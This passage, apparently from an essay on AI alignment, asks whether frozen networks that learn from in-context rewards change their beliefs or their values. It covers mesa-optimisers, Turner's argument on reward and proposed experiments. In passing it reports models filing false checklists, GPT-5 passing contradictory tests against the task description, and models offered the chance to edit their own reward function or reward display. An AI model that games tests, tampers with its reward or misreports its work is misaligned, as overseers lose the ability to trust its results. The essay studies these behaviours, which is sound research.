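An agent whose belief never changed could make the same choice. Suppose it still thinks each cell is equally likely to be the goal, but now cares more about rewards earned when the goal is on the left. It counts each of those rewards as 1.6 and each reward earned when the goal is on the right as 0.4. Going left is then worth 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and going right is worth 0.32, as before.

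This works for any record. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the reward that plan $\pi$ can expect in task $M$ from now on, then

$$\sum_M b_t(M)\,J_M(\pi) = \sum_M b_0(M)\,u_t(M)\,J_M(\pi), \qquad u_t(M) = \frac{b_t(M)}{b_0(M)}.$$

The left side describes an agent with a changed belief $b_t$ and constant values. The right side describes an agent that keeps its original belief $b_0$ and gives rewards in task $M$ the weight $u_t(M)$. The two sides are equal for every plan, including plans that explore first and decide later, so the agent's exploration doesn't show which description is right either. The first description is preferable because the second requires the values to change after each reward by exactly the factor given by Bayes' rule, but this doesn't establish what the network computes.

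The two agents make the same choices, but their predictions differ. If an experimenter asks how likely the left cell is to give a reward, the first agent answers 0.68 and the second answers 0.5. Language models can answer such questions, so asking them is one of the easier ways to tell changed beliefs from changed values. However, the answers may not reflect what drives the choice, as the knowing-doing gap in Gemma showed.

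### Learned inner optimisers

Behaviour leaves the question open, so the difference must lie partly in what the network does internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

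"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and calls its objective the mesa-objective. Training selects that objective only for doing well on the training tasks, so it may differ from the one the developers used. For example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

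These definitions apply to a frozen network because they concern what it computes after training. A bandit network that calculates a total for each arm and picks the largest would count as a very small optimiser. A network that walks back to the cell where it last received a reward would not count, because it compares no alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues named the recurrent agents of 2016 as the closest existing research had come to mesa-optimisers.

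They also offer a rough argument that varied tasks favour inner search. Let $P$ be the total effort of training, $N$ the number of tasks, $x$ the effort the network spends on the task in front of it, and $f(x)$ the training effort needed to build a network that can do this. Training should then settle on

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Training effort is spread over all $N$ tasks, while the network's own search goes entirely to the current one. If producing a network that does $x$ units of search takes $f(x) = x^2$ units of training effort, the best $x$ is $N/2$, provided training can supply that much effort. Doubling the number of tasks then doubles the best amount of inner search. This argument assumes that every task needs a completely different policy. The 81 goals of Dark Room don't, because returning to the rewarded cell works for all of them. Adding tasks therefore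 may not produce an optimiser if a simple rule also covers the new ones.

The paper draws another distinction that brings the two readings closer together. An inner optimiser may have internalised the training objective, or its own objective may "point to" information about the training objective that it gathers from its surroundings. Pointing can take less storage, because the environment supplies part of the content. Hubinger and colleagues were discussing the training objective, but the idea also fits a reward in the context. A network trained on rooms with different goals cannot keep one goal in its weights, so if it pursues anything, it pursues whatever the rewards indicate. The pointer is then fixed, as the first reading requires, and the context supplies the target, as the second requires. It remains unclear whether the pointer leads to the goal cell or to the reward itself.

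### An inner optimiser that only predicts

The clearest inner optimiser found so far has no reward to pursue. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences generated by simple mathematical systems. Their theory was that the frozen network fits a temporary model $\Phi$ to the sequence as it reads, by reducing the squared error

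$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2.$$

The temporary model exists only in the network's activity, and fitting it doesn't change the weights. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the network would form the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and fit a number $\Phi$ that multiplies the first member of each pair to give the second. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives $\Phi = 1$ and predicts 4 as the next item. Two more steps give $\Phi = 1.75$ and a prediction of 7, close to the correct 8.

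A trained network with a single layer of linear attention did almost exactly one such step. Six-layer versions were more complicated, but a formula with 16 parameters per attention head, instead of 3,200, closely matched their performance. In full transformers with softmax, the first layer formed the pairs, and the next item became easier to decode from the activity of later layers. The evidence for these transformers is less direct, because von Oswald and colleagues inferred the algorithm from probes and matching error curves.

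Here the objective, small prediction error, is in the weights, and the context supplies data for the temporary model. This is a small example of the first reading. A reward in the sequence would be another number to predict. But these networks took no actions, so they can't show whether a network that does act would seek rewards.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that such findings apply to real language models. Earlier papers, including one by von Oswald's group, had trained transformers explicitly to learn from examples or had built the weights by hand. One construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in two of LLaMA's weight matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The order of the examples also makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch, while reordering them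 in a prompt changes a language model's answers. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on a few examples and compared it with the original model given those examples in its prompt. The two assigned clearly different probabilities to possible answers.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the later work. The networks in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* learned ordinary next-item prediction, and their method depends on order. Given a list of questions and answers, it pairs each answer with the next question as well as with its own, so reordering the examples changes the pairs. Fine-tuning is also a poor stand-in for fitting a small temporary model, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search for every such model inside LLaMA. But their main point still holds. An algorithm found on a family of artificial sequences need not be the one a language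 model uses on natural text, which is much more varied.

### Reward that shapes a policy without being its target

An agent trained by rewards need not seek them either, according to the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He expects that most agents trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily be reward optimisers, and he later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that do without a model of the environment. The simplest of these changes the weights by

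$$\theta := \theta + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The return $R$ sets the size of the change to the policy, but the policy receives only the state $s$ as input. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, training cannot strengthen that tendency. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

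Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a system with a good understanding of the world would get more reward by choosing actions for their expected reward, so training should tend to select that policy. He thought the agent would learn to value the task rather than the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent may come to value the task early, while the two still match, and may then avoid the experiences that would teach it to value reward. Who is right probably depends on how often the reward is wrong during training and how soon the agent encounters those errors.

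Turner's argument depends on reward strengthening computations through weight updates, which can't happen when the weights are frozen. A reward in the context can affect the next action only as an input. *Two notions of a goal* observes that after a training cut-off an agent optimises only its actions, whereas a continual learner optimises its policy and its actions at the same time. In-context learners don't fit this division neatly, because feedback still changes their policy after the weights are frozen.

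The argument does apply to the earlier training. RL² uses the reward both to scale the weight changes and as an input to the network. A network needs that input to do well on varied bandits, so training strengthens computations that use it. Turner allows that a broad range of tasks may reinforce reward-based thinking, because reward is what the tasks have in common. His best reply is that using a reward is different from seeking it. In Dark Room, a reward shows where the goal is, and reaching the goal always brought the reward, so training did not favour seeking one over the other. In algorithm distillation, the loss does not favour high rewards.

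### Experiments that could separate the readings

Three hypotheses are worth testing separately. The rewards may be evidence about the task, the reward number may itself be what the model seeks, or the model may have adopted the activity that earned the rewards. For a model whose choices demonstrably depend on the rewards, they predict the following:

| Experiment | Rewards are evidence about the task | The model seeks the number | The model has adopted the rewarded activity |
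|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the rewards midway | Switches, but later after a longer record | Same | Carries on |
| Reward something the model was trained to avoid, and explain that the number is meaningless | Avoids it | Does it if the reward is large enough | Depends on how firmly it adopted the activity earlier |
| Offer a command that raises the number and leaves the task undone | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
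| Empty the context | Returns to its starting behaviour | Same | Same |

**Reversal.** In the two-cell room, every reward on the left multiplies the odds that the goal is there by 4, and every visit without a reward divides them by 4. An ideal learner that assumes a fixed goal therefore needs ten failures to cancel ten successes. If a model had instead adopted going left as its own objective, the number of failures needed to change its behavior would not track the number of successes in this way. The closest experiment is in Frozen Lake, where the map changed without announcement. Rentschler and Roberts's model recovered, which is evidence against its having lastingly adopted the old destination as an objective. But the change always came after the same number of episodes, so it is unknown whether a longer record would have delayed the recovery. In the trading experiments, where the goal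 was given in words, Qwen3 kept pursuing its old goal after the researchers rewrote the prompt, but it may have been copying its own earlier trades, which were still in the context.

Kwon and colleagues say they did not test rewards that conflict with a model's prior preferences. They suggest that the effects they did find may have been small because the model could not read the rewards, or because it read them but still followed its own preference about which attempt to imitate. Other experiments came closer to testing such a conflict, with mixed results. Misleading names influenced choices more than rewards did on some bandit tasks, but low rewards for honesty led models to file false checklists. In both cases, the models had reason to treat the rewards as evidence of what the user wanted, so neither result shows whether they adopted the reward as their own objective. These experiments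 lacked a control in which the model is told that a faulty counter produces the numbers and nobody uses them.

The programming tasks with contradictory tests come close to that control because their prompt ranked the written description above the tests, yet GPT-5 often chose to pass the tests anyway. If passing the tests stands in for reward, GPT-5 made the choice that Turner uses to define a reward optimiser. The first reading can also explain this result if training had already made passing tests part of the fixed objective and the context supplied only the particular tests. The high cheating rate with a single submission supports this explanation.

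**Changing the signal.** Suppose the agent in the two-cell room has ten visits left and can instead use a command that sets the reward display to 1 for all of them. Going left every time would give a displayed reward of 6.8 and an expected eight visits to the goal. The command would give a displayed reward of 10 and no visits to the goal. The Bayes-adaptive agent would use the command because its fixed objective is the reward it receives. This test therefore shows whether the agent's objective is the displayed reward or reaching the goal, but not whether that objective came from the weights or the context. Dark Room has no such action. gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini had the chance to edit their own reward function and did not do so without fine-tuning. They may have declined, failed to see the opportunity, or lacked the skill to use it. A fair test would describe the command openly, make it easy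 to use, and first confirm that the model responds to the rewards in ordinary rounds.

A frozen model keeps nothing from its context once that context is emptied, so removing the whole context cannot separate the hypotheses. A temporary objective can still be harmful. A defender of the second reading can point out that a model running a business for a simulated year acts from its context throughout, so how it would behave with an empty context makes no difference to its customers.

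Deleting the rewards from the context but leaving the actions is a more informative test. A model that relied on the rewards should become less certain, while one that copies its own record should continue as before. Several models that took over a trading record that had drifted from its goal did continue towards the wrong goal, so a record of actions can pass on an objective without any rewards.

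An outside program can also save a model's notes and load them into the next context, and the wording of those notes matters. "Left was rewarded 8 times out of 10" gives the next run evidence that new results can outweigh, while "always go left" gives it a goal without any supporting evidence.
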